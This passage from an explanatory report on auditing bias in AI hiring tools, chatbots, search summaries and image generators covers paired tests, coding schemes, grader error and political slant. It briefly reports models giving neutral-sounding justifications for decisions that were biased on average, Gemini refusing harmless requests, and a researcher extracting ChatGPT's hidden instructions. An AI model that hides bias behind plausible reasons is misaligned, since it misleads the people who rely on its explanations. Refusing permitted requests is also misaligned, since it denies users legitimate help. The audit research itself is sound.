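When the models instead scored the same résumés one at a time from 1 to 10, the average advantage for women was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no single model showed a significant gap. This is probably because similar applicants often get the same score on a coarse scale, while a forced choice doesn't allow ties, so a slight preference can decide the result. Because Rozado's résumés were deliberately close in quality, the 56.9% applies best to a shortlist of similar finalists, and a clearly stronger applicant might be chosen under any name.

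*Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a second study by Rozado (2026) for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, extended the method to 24 kinds of decisions. The 20 models tested chose women 56.4% of the time when the choice brought a benefit, such as a loan or a promotion. When it brought a harm, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose men 51.3% of the time. A general preference for women should have led the models to pick men for the harms by a similar margin, so the preference seems to be narrower. Ethnicity made a tiny difference to the benefits, which disappeared when Rozado deleted the line stating it and left only the names.

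### Dialect and accent

A writer's dialect runs through a whole application, unlike a name, which takes up one line. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested both cues on 19 models and collected about 4 million answers. In the names test, models read short biographies that differed only in the first name and answered yes-or-no questions about 39 traits. In the dialect test, they read 15 introductions and 20 messages, each in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own consistent grammar.

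All 19 models were more likely to call a person hireable under a Black name than under a White one, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But every model was less likely to call a writer hireable if they wrote in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), by 30.5 points. An auditor who tested only names would have reported a small advantage for Black applicants and missed an AAVE penalty about ten times as large.

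The names test also revealed stereotypes that a hiring decision alone would not show. Models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident, and people with Black names as 6 points less self-disciplined. Many of these gaps were small. For example, 18 of 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was 1.2 points and only one model's gap was significant. Across all groups, traits and models, 116 of 2,964 tests were significant after correction. Törnberg excluded missing answers, and because of safety filtering, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only about 70% of the names questions. If a model refuses more often for one group, excluding the refusals can shift the measured gap.

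The dialect test isolates a single detail less cleanly than a name swap does. AAVE texts scored 77 points lower on professional tone, but tone depends partly on formality, and equally casual writing in another variety of English might also lose points. Törnberg attributes the gap to prejudice against the dialect in the training text. A third version of each text, in casual Standard English, would help separate the two explanations. Formality is a weaker explanation for the gap in hireability scores, since the content was identical, and it hardly accounts for the 18-point gap in intelligence scores.

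The dialect penalty also appears outside the United States. Every model tested, including GPT-5 and Llama, rated speakers of regional German dialects less favorably than speakers of Standard German, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025).

When a model accepts speech, the speaker's accent may also change its answer. *VIBE* (2026), a benchmark built on recordings of real speakers, compares answers to different accents across five tasks. In a check with 24 speakers, the average disparity score was highest when the models gave advice (8.25) and lowest when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). The models ranked similarly on a separate set of recordings. Audits that focus on hiring, as most do, may therefore miss larger accent bias in other tasks.

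Dialect gaps may also be harder to remove than name gaps. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) presents evidence that dialect gaps enter at every stage of building a language model, and that a fix at one stage narrows the gap it targets but does not close the underlying one.

### Blame in matched conflicts

Paired tests also work for judgments of conduct. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to treating someone badly and asks for an opinion. In one, the user has taken a couple's money for feeding bees and spent it on something else. Each scenario has one version that opens with "I am a man" and another that opens with "I am a woman". An AI grader scored ten models' answers for harsh wording, empathy and blame.

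In conflicts between couples, the models put full blame on men more often than on women, by 23 percentage points on average. In public conflicts, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work, the gap was 6 points. A second AI grader agreed on the direction of 97.5% of the gaps. When human readers made comparisons, they agreed with the grader about 76–83% of the time, depending on the measure.

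The two figures measure different things. In the public conflicts, only the user's gender changed. In the couples' conflicts, the partner's gender changed too, so the comparison is between a man wronging a woman and a woman wronging a man. A model may rate a man's threat to a woman as more dangerous because of differences in physical strength, for instance, and an auditor might or might not count that as bias. The scenarios also differ, so the 17-point difference can't be attributed to the partner alone. Adding same-sex couples would make four versions of each scenario and separate the effect of the user's gender from that of the partner's.

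### What a name swap misses

A name can suggest a birth decade, a region or the parents' income as well as race and gender, so a gap between Emily and Lakisha could be partly about class. Lists of "distinctive" names add to the problem because many members of a group have no such name. Törnberg, for example, selected the 20 most distinctive male and female names for each group. It helps to use names from the same age range and a similar social background, and to report the result for each name. If two or three names produce most of the gap, race is probably not the whole explanation. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) point out that names barely signal membership in many other groups, so their benchmark, *ImplicitBBQ*, conveys identity through characteristics instead.

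Other cues present the same difficulty. *Minimal But Conditional* found only one systematic preference, which was for applicants who appeared more experienced. Most of that preference came from the way the résumés were built, though it could have been mistaken for age bias.

A model may also recognize the test, because its training text probably includes accounts of the well-known experiment that compares near-identical résumés under Black and White names. Vedula and colleagues observe that models increasingly suppress biased answers when a prompt states a person's identity, but may still show bias when the cue is indirect. This could explain the difference Karvonen and Marks found between simple and realistic prompts. A simpler possible explanation is that a rule to accept only the top 10% makes more applicants borderline cases.

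Asking the model for its reasons isn't a reliable way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models generated neutral-sounding justifications for decisions that were biased on average.

In Rozado's test of paired résumés, the gender gap disappeared when he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels between men and women. But he had told the models that wrote the résumés to leave out any gender cues, so only the names indicated gender. Real résumés can also reveal it by mentioning women's colleges, sports teams or parental leave.

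Karvonen and Marks tested one such leak. They took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly White university of similar standing in the same city. The models' decisions became biased again. Since a college can also signal prestige, the researchers looked for the cause inside the models:

1. They ran the model on separate texts about Black and White people and averaged its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for each group.
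2. The difference between the averages gave them a "race direction".
3. While the model read the résumés, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction.

The gap between the colleges shrank considerably, which suggests that inferred race had caused much of it. Across all the hiring tests, the same edit and a matching one for gender always brought gaps below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. Making these edits requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use them on a closed product.

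A name swap also holds constant the other things that differ between real groups of applicants, such as where they studied and how they write, so a tool can pass the test and still reject one group far more often. The adverse impact ratio measures this gap. It is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and New York City requires employers to report it for automated hiring tools. If 30% of men and 21% of women are selected for interview, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 threshold that US regulators use to flag possible discrimination.

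The ratio has the opposite weakness, because it can't separate bias from differences in qualifications. Gaebler and colleagues calculated it for their real Texas applicants before changing any names. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones when only a score of 5 counted as selection, and worse when a score of 4 was enough. The estimates were also imprecise because the sample had only 801 people.

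Large samples of real decisions are rare because employers and vendors hold the data. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes a study of 4 million applications to 150 employers that all used one vendor's screening tool. The study found that such tools increase racial bias and shut the same people out of jobs. Swapping names could not have shown this, because the harm depends on who applies and how many employers use the same tool.

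### Why the audits disagree

Even audits of the same model can produce different results. Gao and colleagues found no clear gap between Black and White names in Llama 3.3 70B. *FAIRE* (2025), which changed activities on the résumé as well as names, lists the same model among those with a stronger negative bias, especially against Asian and Black résumés. GPT-3.5 favored White names when it gave one-word answers about entry-level jobs, but favored minority applicants when it wrote a summary before scoring aspiring teachers.

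Such contradictions can arise without anyone making a mistake, because the task, the cue, the form of the answer and the strictness of the cutoff can each change the result. Few audits vary more than one or two of these. An employer can therefore learn little about its own tool from a published gap, even one for the same model, unless the audit's setup is close to its own.

The newer gaps in favor of women and Black applicants have two main explanations. Gaebler and colleagues hypothesize that developers overcorrect, because they know outsiders will test their models with Black and White names on résumés and so train against that bias. Törnberg's results support this, because the advantage for Black names appears in hireability, the trait that auditors check most, while other stereotypes and the dialect penalty remain. The OpenAI models in Gao and colleagues' panel, with race gaps of +2.12,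 −0.61 and then −0.14 points, would also fit overcorrection that was later reduced. But three models of different types are weak evidence for a trend, and the researchers could not see how OpenAI trained them. The second explanation, which Rozado leaves open, is that the tilt may come from the original training text.

The other explanation is that the effects are small and depend on the setup. *Minimal But Conditional* supports this, as does Rozado's finding of almost no gender gap when models scored résumés one at a time. But if setup were the only cause, some gaps should go one way and some the other. All 13 of the later models Gao and colleagues tested favored Black names, though often by too little to be significant, and all 22 of Rozado's favored women. The models aren't independent, since developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, but such agreement suggests a common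 cause.

The two explanations are compatible. Models may share a weak tilt that a forced choice or a strict cutoff then magnifies. The evidence for this magnification is much stronger than the evidence about where the tilt comes from. To test for overcorrection, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, which is possible when a developer publishes both versions. Si and colleagues did this on a small scale with versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, using their conflict scenarios, and found that the later training often increased the harshness toward men. The same comparison with résumés would directly test the overcorrection theory in hiring.

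## Measuring stereotypes and slant in stories and open answers

Software can count hiring decisions directly, but someone first has to turn a story or a page of advice into numbers. Social scientists call this content analysis, and they used it on newspapers and television long before chatbots existed.

### Turning text into data

Suppose the employment office's chatbot writes short profiles of people who found work at the job fair, and an auditor suspects that it praises women for warmth and men for skill. The prompt must not suggest which trait to praise, so the auditor should use "profile someone who found a job at the fair" rather than "profile a caring nurse." A version that names no group also helps, because it shows the model's default. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), which analyzes 11,800 stories by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, includes 50 written without a specified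 nationality for this purpose.

To detect a stereotype, an auditor needs many outputs, preferably from many prompts, because the stereotype appears only in their distribution. A single profile of a warm woman isn't evidence of a stereotype, since some women are warm.

The next step is to write a coding scheme, a list of categories with rules for the hard cases. Character traits are harder to code than pronouns. *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), an op-ed about 112 story prompts, reported that four chatbots gave men plans and ambitions and gave women emotions and relationships. If a woman in a story hopes to reopen her mother's bakery, one labeler might code that as an ambition and another as a relationship. The rules for such cases have to be worked out on practice texts before the real labeling starts. Labelers have stereotypes too, so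 names and pronouns should be masked wherever the category allows it.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people then label the same sample independently. Suppose they read 100 profiles and label whether each one credits the person's success to a spouse or parent, which few profiles do.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 3 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 87 |

They agree on 90 of 100 profiles, which sounds good. But each coder said no to 92 profiles, and two people who did that at random would agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

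κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.853. Kappa is therefore 0.047/0.147, or about 0.32, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If each coder had said yes to half of the profiles, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

The table shows that at least one coder saw the trait in 13 profiles, but both saw it in only three. Both coders would still report a rate of 8%, so matching totals are no evidence that two people are measuring the same thing. Kappa also falls when a trait is rare, even if the coders are careful, so an audit should publish the whole table alongside kappa.

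### When the grader is biased

Half a million stories are too many for people to read, so most large audits use an AI grader, a language model that applies the coding scheme. Random grading mistakes tend to obscure a real gap between groups, while mistakes that depend on the group can create a gap where none exists.

Suppose a chatbot describes the person as emotional in 20% of its profiles of men and 20% of its profiles of women. The grader catches 90% of these in both groups. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other profiles of men and 15% of the other profiles of women, perhaps because it scores the same sentence differently after "she". It will report 22% for men and 30% for women, an 8-point gap caused entirely by the grader's errors.

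A hand-labeled subset exposes the problem if the auditor draws it at random from each group, includes texts the grader did not flag, and compares error rates by group instead of overall. With those rates the auditor can undo the error:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For women this gives (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 20%, and for men (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 20%. The hand-labeled subset has to be fairly large. With 100 profiles per group, about 80 would lack the trait, and the 10-point difference in false alarms would have a margin of error of about 9 points. A second AI grader is a weaker check than a human, because two models trained on similar text can have the same bias and agree perfectly.

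### Animal stories

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), a University of Washington study, asked six models to continue a line in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere. The researchers varied the animal (seven), the place (four) and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. They coded the pronoun used for the animal, one of the simplest coding schemes available. They presented the work in June, and UW News publicized it in August in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026).

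| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| 1,327 people | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

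Finkley and colleagues compared the models with a survey in which people completed almost the same line, and concluded that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a female animal. But the people wrote only about animals going to the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of animals were female, which makes the factor closer to five, and 31.6% were male, a smaller share than in the people's stories. The models wrote more animals with no gender instead. Compared with the people's stories, the share of female animals was about four-fifths lower, and the share of male animals was about one-fifth lower. The survey respondents were also readers of a data-journalism site, and women outnumbered men among those who gave their gender.

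The researchers used software to match pronouns to characters and checked it on 200 hand-labeled stories, 50 per category. Its precision on the feminine label was 0.80, so about one in five animals it labeled female was not female. The true share of females may therefore be lower than the published 2.2%.

Walsh suspects that companies train models to avoid gender as a guard against bias, and that this erases female characters. The table only partly supports her. OLMo3 avoided gender most often, but when it did assign gender, the balance was close to the human one. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least and wrote the most male characters. The press release's phrase "kids stories" goes a little beyond the data, because the prompt never mentions children and the researchers didn't test a children's product such as Google's Gemini Storybook.

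### StereoTales

Pronouns are a useful measure when researchers already know which stereotype they are looking for. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) was designed to find stereotypes without listing them first. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and let the model fill in the rest. Combining 79 attribute values with 36 situations, from playing chess to robbing a grocery store, gave 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the materials by hand into nine languages besides English, and 23 models wrote one story per prompt in each language, about 650,000 in all.

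Three small AI models then read every story and recorded the character's age, job, education and so on, by majority vote. The main measure is lift:

lift = P(trait, given the group) / P(trait)

If 30% of a model's Jewish characters work in finance and 10% of all its characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. This rule misses any trait that more than half of all characters share, because its lift can never reach 2, however unevenly the model assigns it. Lift also compares each group with all of the model's characters rather than with a real population, so true and harmless patterns, such as older people being retired, pass the filter too.

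To separate those from stereotypes, the researchers asked 247 people in the UK, about 90% of them White, to rate on a five-point scale whether each association "reinforces a harmful stereotype". The raters saw the associations but not the stories. About 15% of the associations had a median rating of 4 or more, which counted as harmful. Every model produced some of these, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. Between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models (the paper gives both figures). Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations even though it scores 99.7% on BBQ, the multiple-choice stereotype test, so a model can recognize a stereotype on a test and still write it into stories.

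The harm ratings are the least reliable part. Each association got only about eight ratings, and the one ranked fifth most harmful is that city dwellers tend to be childless, which few people would consider a dangerous prejudice. The ranking of individual associations deserves little weight, though the overall pattern doesn't depend on any one of them. UK raters may also miss slurs that are obvious in Hindi or Arabic. This matters because roughly half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in at most two languages.

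Le Jeune and colleagues also had the 23 models rate the same associations, which makes the study a good test of AI graders. The models' average ratings correlated with the human panel's at 0.62. Compared with the panel, the models underrated harm in stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, and slightly overrated it for gender. An auditor who used them as graders would find too few problems with how a chatbot writes about poor people, even though education, employment and income are among the attributes where harmful associations were most common.

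The researchers checked the AI labels against only 30 stories that they had labeled by hand, in English and French. The AI labels contradicted the hand labels in about 5% of cases, rising to 13% for profession and immigration status. Nobody checked the labels in the other eight languages. If a labeling model guesses a character's job from a stereotype, the study will attribute that stereotype to the model that wrote the story.

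The prompt also asks for a story that reveals the character's social background, which ordinary users rarely request, so the counts are a poor guide to how often people encounter such stereotypes by accident. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt reduced the harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

All but one of the researchers work for Giskard, which LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes as an AI security specialist. Such a firm gains when a study finds that every model has a problem that the standard tests miss. The paper's funding disclosure section is blank. But Giskard released the stories, labels and code, so a skeptic can rescore the stories with another panel.

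### "I'm alone with an Algerian"

LeMagIT connected StereoTales with an uproar about Google's Gemini in August 2026. Most of the viral examples came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, not from the Gemini chatbot. By August 20, a Reddit user had noticed that searches for "I'm alone with" followed by the names of certain groups produced safety warnings. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) repeated the search with "an African" and got advice to lock the door and call emergency services.

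The story spread in France three days later, when a comedian compared two searches on video. According to Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, Google's answer for a woman alone with an Italian was to enjoy the Italian charm but trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. When the man was Algerian, the answer gave the police number by its second sentence. Whether a study detects this difference depends on its coding scheme. Both answers mention safety, so coders would have to record something more specific, such as whether an answer gives an emergency number.

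Journalists then ran their own tests. Imperatrice (2026) wrote in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* that the Gemini chatbot and Google's AI Mode were also affected. Saliou tried Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude and found that all three favored the Western nationalities over several African ones, to varying degrees, and portrayed Roma people as dangerous.

The widest test came from the Italian fact-checking site Facta. *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* (Capoccia, 2026) describes searches in Italian for 45 nationalities on August 26 and 27, after Google said it had solved the problem. Searches written as a woman alone with a Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian or Albanian man returned the same emergency message each time. Searches about Indian and Chinese men, which had triggered warnings in English, did not trigger them in Italian. When Facta searched as a man alone with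 a woman, only the search about an Albanian woman produced a warning.

Some results contradicted each other. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) got a harmful answer when the query named a Muslim, but none when it named a Christian or a Hindu. Facta, using Italian queries, got a warning for a Christian but none for a Muslim, and a warning for a White person but none for a Black person. Mitra, who researches search engines, thinks the answers almost certainly vary with the place, time and user, and possibly at random.

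Many people reproduced the warnings, so there is little doubt that Google's answers differed by group, but none of these accounts includes a rate. A proper audit would repeat each search in several languages. It would also include a baseline search that names no group, "I'm alone with a man", because a search engine might reasonably offer a helpline in response to that too. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether the word "Algerian" triggered a warning or the word "Italian" suppressed one.

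### Effort as well as answers

In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026, Messi Lee and Calvin Lai looked at how much reasoning models do before they answer, and not only at what they write. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words under one set of pairings, such as men with career and women with family, and then under the reverse. People tend to be slower when the pairings go against a stereotype. For models, Lee and Lai counted reasoning tokens instead of seconds. These tokens are the pieces of text a model generates as it reasons step by step before answering.

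In the preprint, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models used more tokens on pairings that ran against a stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, apparently because its reasoning dwelt on bias and stereotypes. This exception makes the measure hard to interpret, since extra tokens can mean that an association is unfamiliar or that the model is being careful, and the only way to tell is to read the reasoning. A difference in token counts also harms nobody if the final answers are the same, so it is better evidence of how a model works than of how it treats people.

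*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores answers in a related test, in which the model assigns each word in two lists to one of two groups. The score is the share of stereotypical assignments in the first list plus the share in the second, minus 1. A model that assigns 8 of 10 career words to men and 7 of 10 family words to women scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, and one with no tendency either way scores about 0. The study compared scores with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning reduced the bias only in some cases.

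### Political slant

Early tests of political slant used multiple-choice questionnaires written for people, and most placed chatbots left of center. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models often answered differently when they could write freely instead of picking an option. Few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so the AI companies' own tests score open answers.

OpenAI's test of political bias, published in October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, worded from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. An AI grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, stoking the user's anger, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. Neutral prompts got nearly neutral answers, and charged liberal prompts got the most biased ones.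 GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than the older o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107).

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so counting them all makes ChatGPT look less biased than it is on political questions. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

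Anthropic's November 2025 test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay in favor of the Democrats' health policy and another in favor of the Republicans'. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. It rated 97% of pairs even-handed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The order of the top four means little, because a score of 95% would have a margin of about 1.2 points even if all the pairs were independent, and nine pairs on the same topic are unlikely to be. Claude also ran with its usual system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

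Anthropic checked its grader, Claude, against GPT-5 in the same role. The two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. Chance inflates both figures. If each model approved 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and 92% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.56.

People outside the companies see more slant. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived most models as leaning left, and respondents saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's. The study predates GPT-5, so it can't refute the claim that GPT-5 improved, but its results appear to conflict with OpenAI's low bias scores for its older models. The most likely reason is that the two tests measure different things. An answer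 can avoid all five faults that OpenAI measures and still seem liberal to most readers because of which facts it puts first.

### What neutral means

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to state uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with instructions that rely largely on paperwork from vendors, such as model documentation, a use policy and a way for users to report bad outputs.

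Neither principle has a required score. The second also depends on intent, which no test of outputs can establish. A model that leans left because its training text does might satisfy it, while one whose developer deliberately corrected the lean might not. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and names no counterpart on the right. Its supporters see this as correcting an existing tilt, and its critics see it as a partisan definition of neutrality.

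Companies and researchers also disagree among themselves about what counts as neutral. Anthropic's test defines neutrality as symmetry, which is easy to score and doesn't require the auditor to know who is right. But two equally bad essays pass, as do two equally persuasive essays on whether vaccines cause autism, where the evidence is all on one side and equal treatment would mislead the reader. Westwood and colleagues leave the judgment to the public, whose political center varies by year and country. In a 2025 position paper, Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible because every choice of what to mention favors someone, and that developers should approximate it and be open about how they do so.

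Finkley and colleagues make a similar complaint about gender. Calling every animal "it" looks neutral but leaves stories with almost no female characters. They would prefer models to spread genders more evenly across stories, which is neutrality over many outputs instead of within each one. That seems right for stories, because a character's gender doesn't mislead the reader. It works badly for political advice, where half of the users would get a liberal answer and half a conservative one, instead of everyone getting a balanced one.

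For open answers, an auditor can at least separate questions of value from questions of fact. Symmetry is a fair test of answers to questions of value, such as whether the city should raise its minimum wage. If the question is factual, such as whether local employment fell after the last increase, the answer has to match the evidence even if one party dislikes it. People will disagree about how to classify questions, so coders from both parties should do it, and the audit should publish their level of agreement (kappa).

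## Auditing who and what image generators show

A chatbot can write about a nurse without mentioning gender, but a picture of a nurse has to show a particular person. The image generator fills in whatever gender, age, skin tone and surroundings the request leaves out, and auditors count what it fills in.

Three investigations in 2023 made this kind of audit well known. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download, produced racial and gender stereotypes from neutral prompts and linked some groups with poverty and subordination. According to the summary in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), neither the safeguards in OpenAI's DALL-E nor carefully expanded prompts solved the problem. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues examined images of 150 occupations from Stable Diffusion and other models and found that they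 showed mostly men and mostly White people, as Gupta and Brown (2026) note in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. Bloomberg compared more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images with US statistics and reported that women were about 3% of the judges pictured but 34% of US judges.

By then OpenAI was already adjusting its outputs. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in July 2022 the company changed DALL-E 2 so that its images would reflect the diversity of the world's population when a request didn't specify race or gender. In December 2023 a researcher extracted instructions from ChatGPT that required it to give the people in a picture a gender and an ancestry, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". That rule disappeared the following month.

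In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers from 1943. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without accounting for cases where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Gemini would have scored very well on an audit that measured only diversity, so a good set of prompts includes some for which history or geography determines who should appear.

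### Taking the pictures and labeling them

The basic prompt names a role and leaves out the trait under study, as in "a photo of a nurse". Gupta and Brown used five such wordings for each of 20 occupations and made 20 images per wording with each of four Stable Diffusion versions. The resulting 8,000 images include 100 per occupation and version, enough for a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The share of men varied between wordings, with an average standard deviation of 9.6 to 13.3 points depending on the version. Much of that variation is probably noise, because with only 20 images per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points in an occupation where 80% of the pictures show men.

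As in tests of text, auditors should generate each image in a new chat and count refusals by group. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) reports that two OpenAI systems disproportionately refused political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries, even though the researchers retried each refused prompt up to five times.

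Someone then has to label the people in the pictures. A generated person has no gender identity or ancestry, so a label can only record how the person looks to a rater. Audits should therefore report "perceived as a woman", let raters answer "unclear", and have two people label a subset and report how closely their labels agree. Software usually offers fewer options. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which labeled each image "Man" or "Woman", so their results cannot show how often non-binary people appear. They also used a setting that makes DeepFace continue when it finds no face. A firefighter seen from behind would still get a gender label, so their report that the software detected faces in every image is weak evidence that every image showed a face.

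### Correcting for the software's mistakes

Suppose software labels 30% of a generator's engineers as women. On a hand-labeled subset, it detects 80% of the women and wrongly labels 5% of the men. The correction for a biased AI grader works here too:

corrected share = (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 33%

In 1,000 pictures of 333 women and 667 men, the software would correctly label about 267 of the women and mislabel 33 of the men as women, giving the 300 women it counted.

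Dividing by 0.75 also widens the margin of error, from 9 points to 12 with 100 pictures. The two error rates are themselves uncertain. If the 80% detection rate comes from 50 hand-labeled women, the real rate could plausibly be as low as 69%, which would put the share of women at 39%, or as high as 91%, which would put it at 29%.

Error rates for one occupation don't carry over to another. If the software treats a hard hat as a sign of a man and detects only 60% of the women engineers, the corrected share rises to 45%. Skin tone also matters, since earlier research found commercial face-analysis systems much less accurate for darker-skinned women. When the share of women the software reports is below its false-alarm rate, say 3%, the formula gives a negative number. The software then can't distinguish the true share from zero, and a person should label those pictures.

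Gupta and Brown did not correct for DeepFace's labeling errors. One of them checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. If both errors were women labeled as men, the overall share of women would rise from 24% to about 28%. For the true share to be 50%, DeepFace would have to miss more than half of the women, so their finding that men dominate is secure. Results for occupations closer to an even split are less secure.

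### Variety, and clusters without labels

A generator can show women in exactly half of its pictures and still draw the same young woman every time. Auditors therefore need a measure of variety alongside the share. One is the Vendi score, which Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) used in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, a study of disability. Software first turns each picture into a list of numbers, or embedding, and records in a table how similar every pair of pictures is. Then

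Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by the number of pictures. Each eigenvalue is roughly the fraction of the set that one distinct kind of picture takes up. A set of identical pictures scores 1. Two unrelated kinds of picture in equal numbers score 2, and a 75–25 split between them scores about 1.75.

The same embeddings let an auditor group pictures without choosing categories beforehand. Clustering software puts similar pictures together, and the auditor then looks at what each group contains and which prompts produced it. This avoids forcing faces into two genders or a handful of races, and it can reveal patterns that nobody thought to count. In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025), an automatic comparison showed that one fast version of Stable Diffusion tended to put glasses on women in office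 jobs but not on men.

Someone still has to interpret the clusters, and the embedding model may itself be biased. It may group pictures by lighting or background instead of by the people in them. When *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) compared the biases its software found with those that people identified, the two agreed on the direction of the bias 72.3% of the time. Clustering is a good way to find hypotheses, which an auditor can then test by labeling new pictures.

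### Where skew enters

Image models learn from pictures paired with captions, mostly from the web. If most captioned photos of surgeons show men, the model learns that association. Filtering these pictures can also introduce bias. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI's earlier filters for sexual content removed a disproportionate number of images of women, and the company relaxed them for DALL·E 3 partly to reduce the resulting bias.

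Bias can also enter through the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Several Stable Diffusion versions use an encoder called CLIP. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) measured how close CLIP places an occupation to its male and female versions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. "Nurse" scored 0.973 with "female nurse" and 0.951 with "male nurse", while "firefighter" scored 0.919 with its female version and 0.971 with its male one. A prompt that mentions no gender can therefore lean toward one before image generation begins. Stable Diffusion also inherits CLIP's associations between faces and traits such as trustworthiness, according to research that *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarizes.

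Developers then tune models toward pictures preferred by people or by software trained on people's ratings. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this tuning is one reason generated people are so good-looking. It also cites work showing that the software used to filter training pictures by aesthetic quality gives higher scores to pictures of some demographic groups. But the paper's audit couldn't isolate the effect of tuning, because each new model changes the data, filters and design at the same time.

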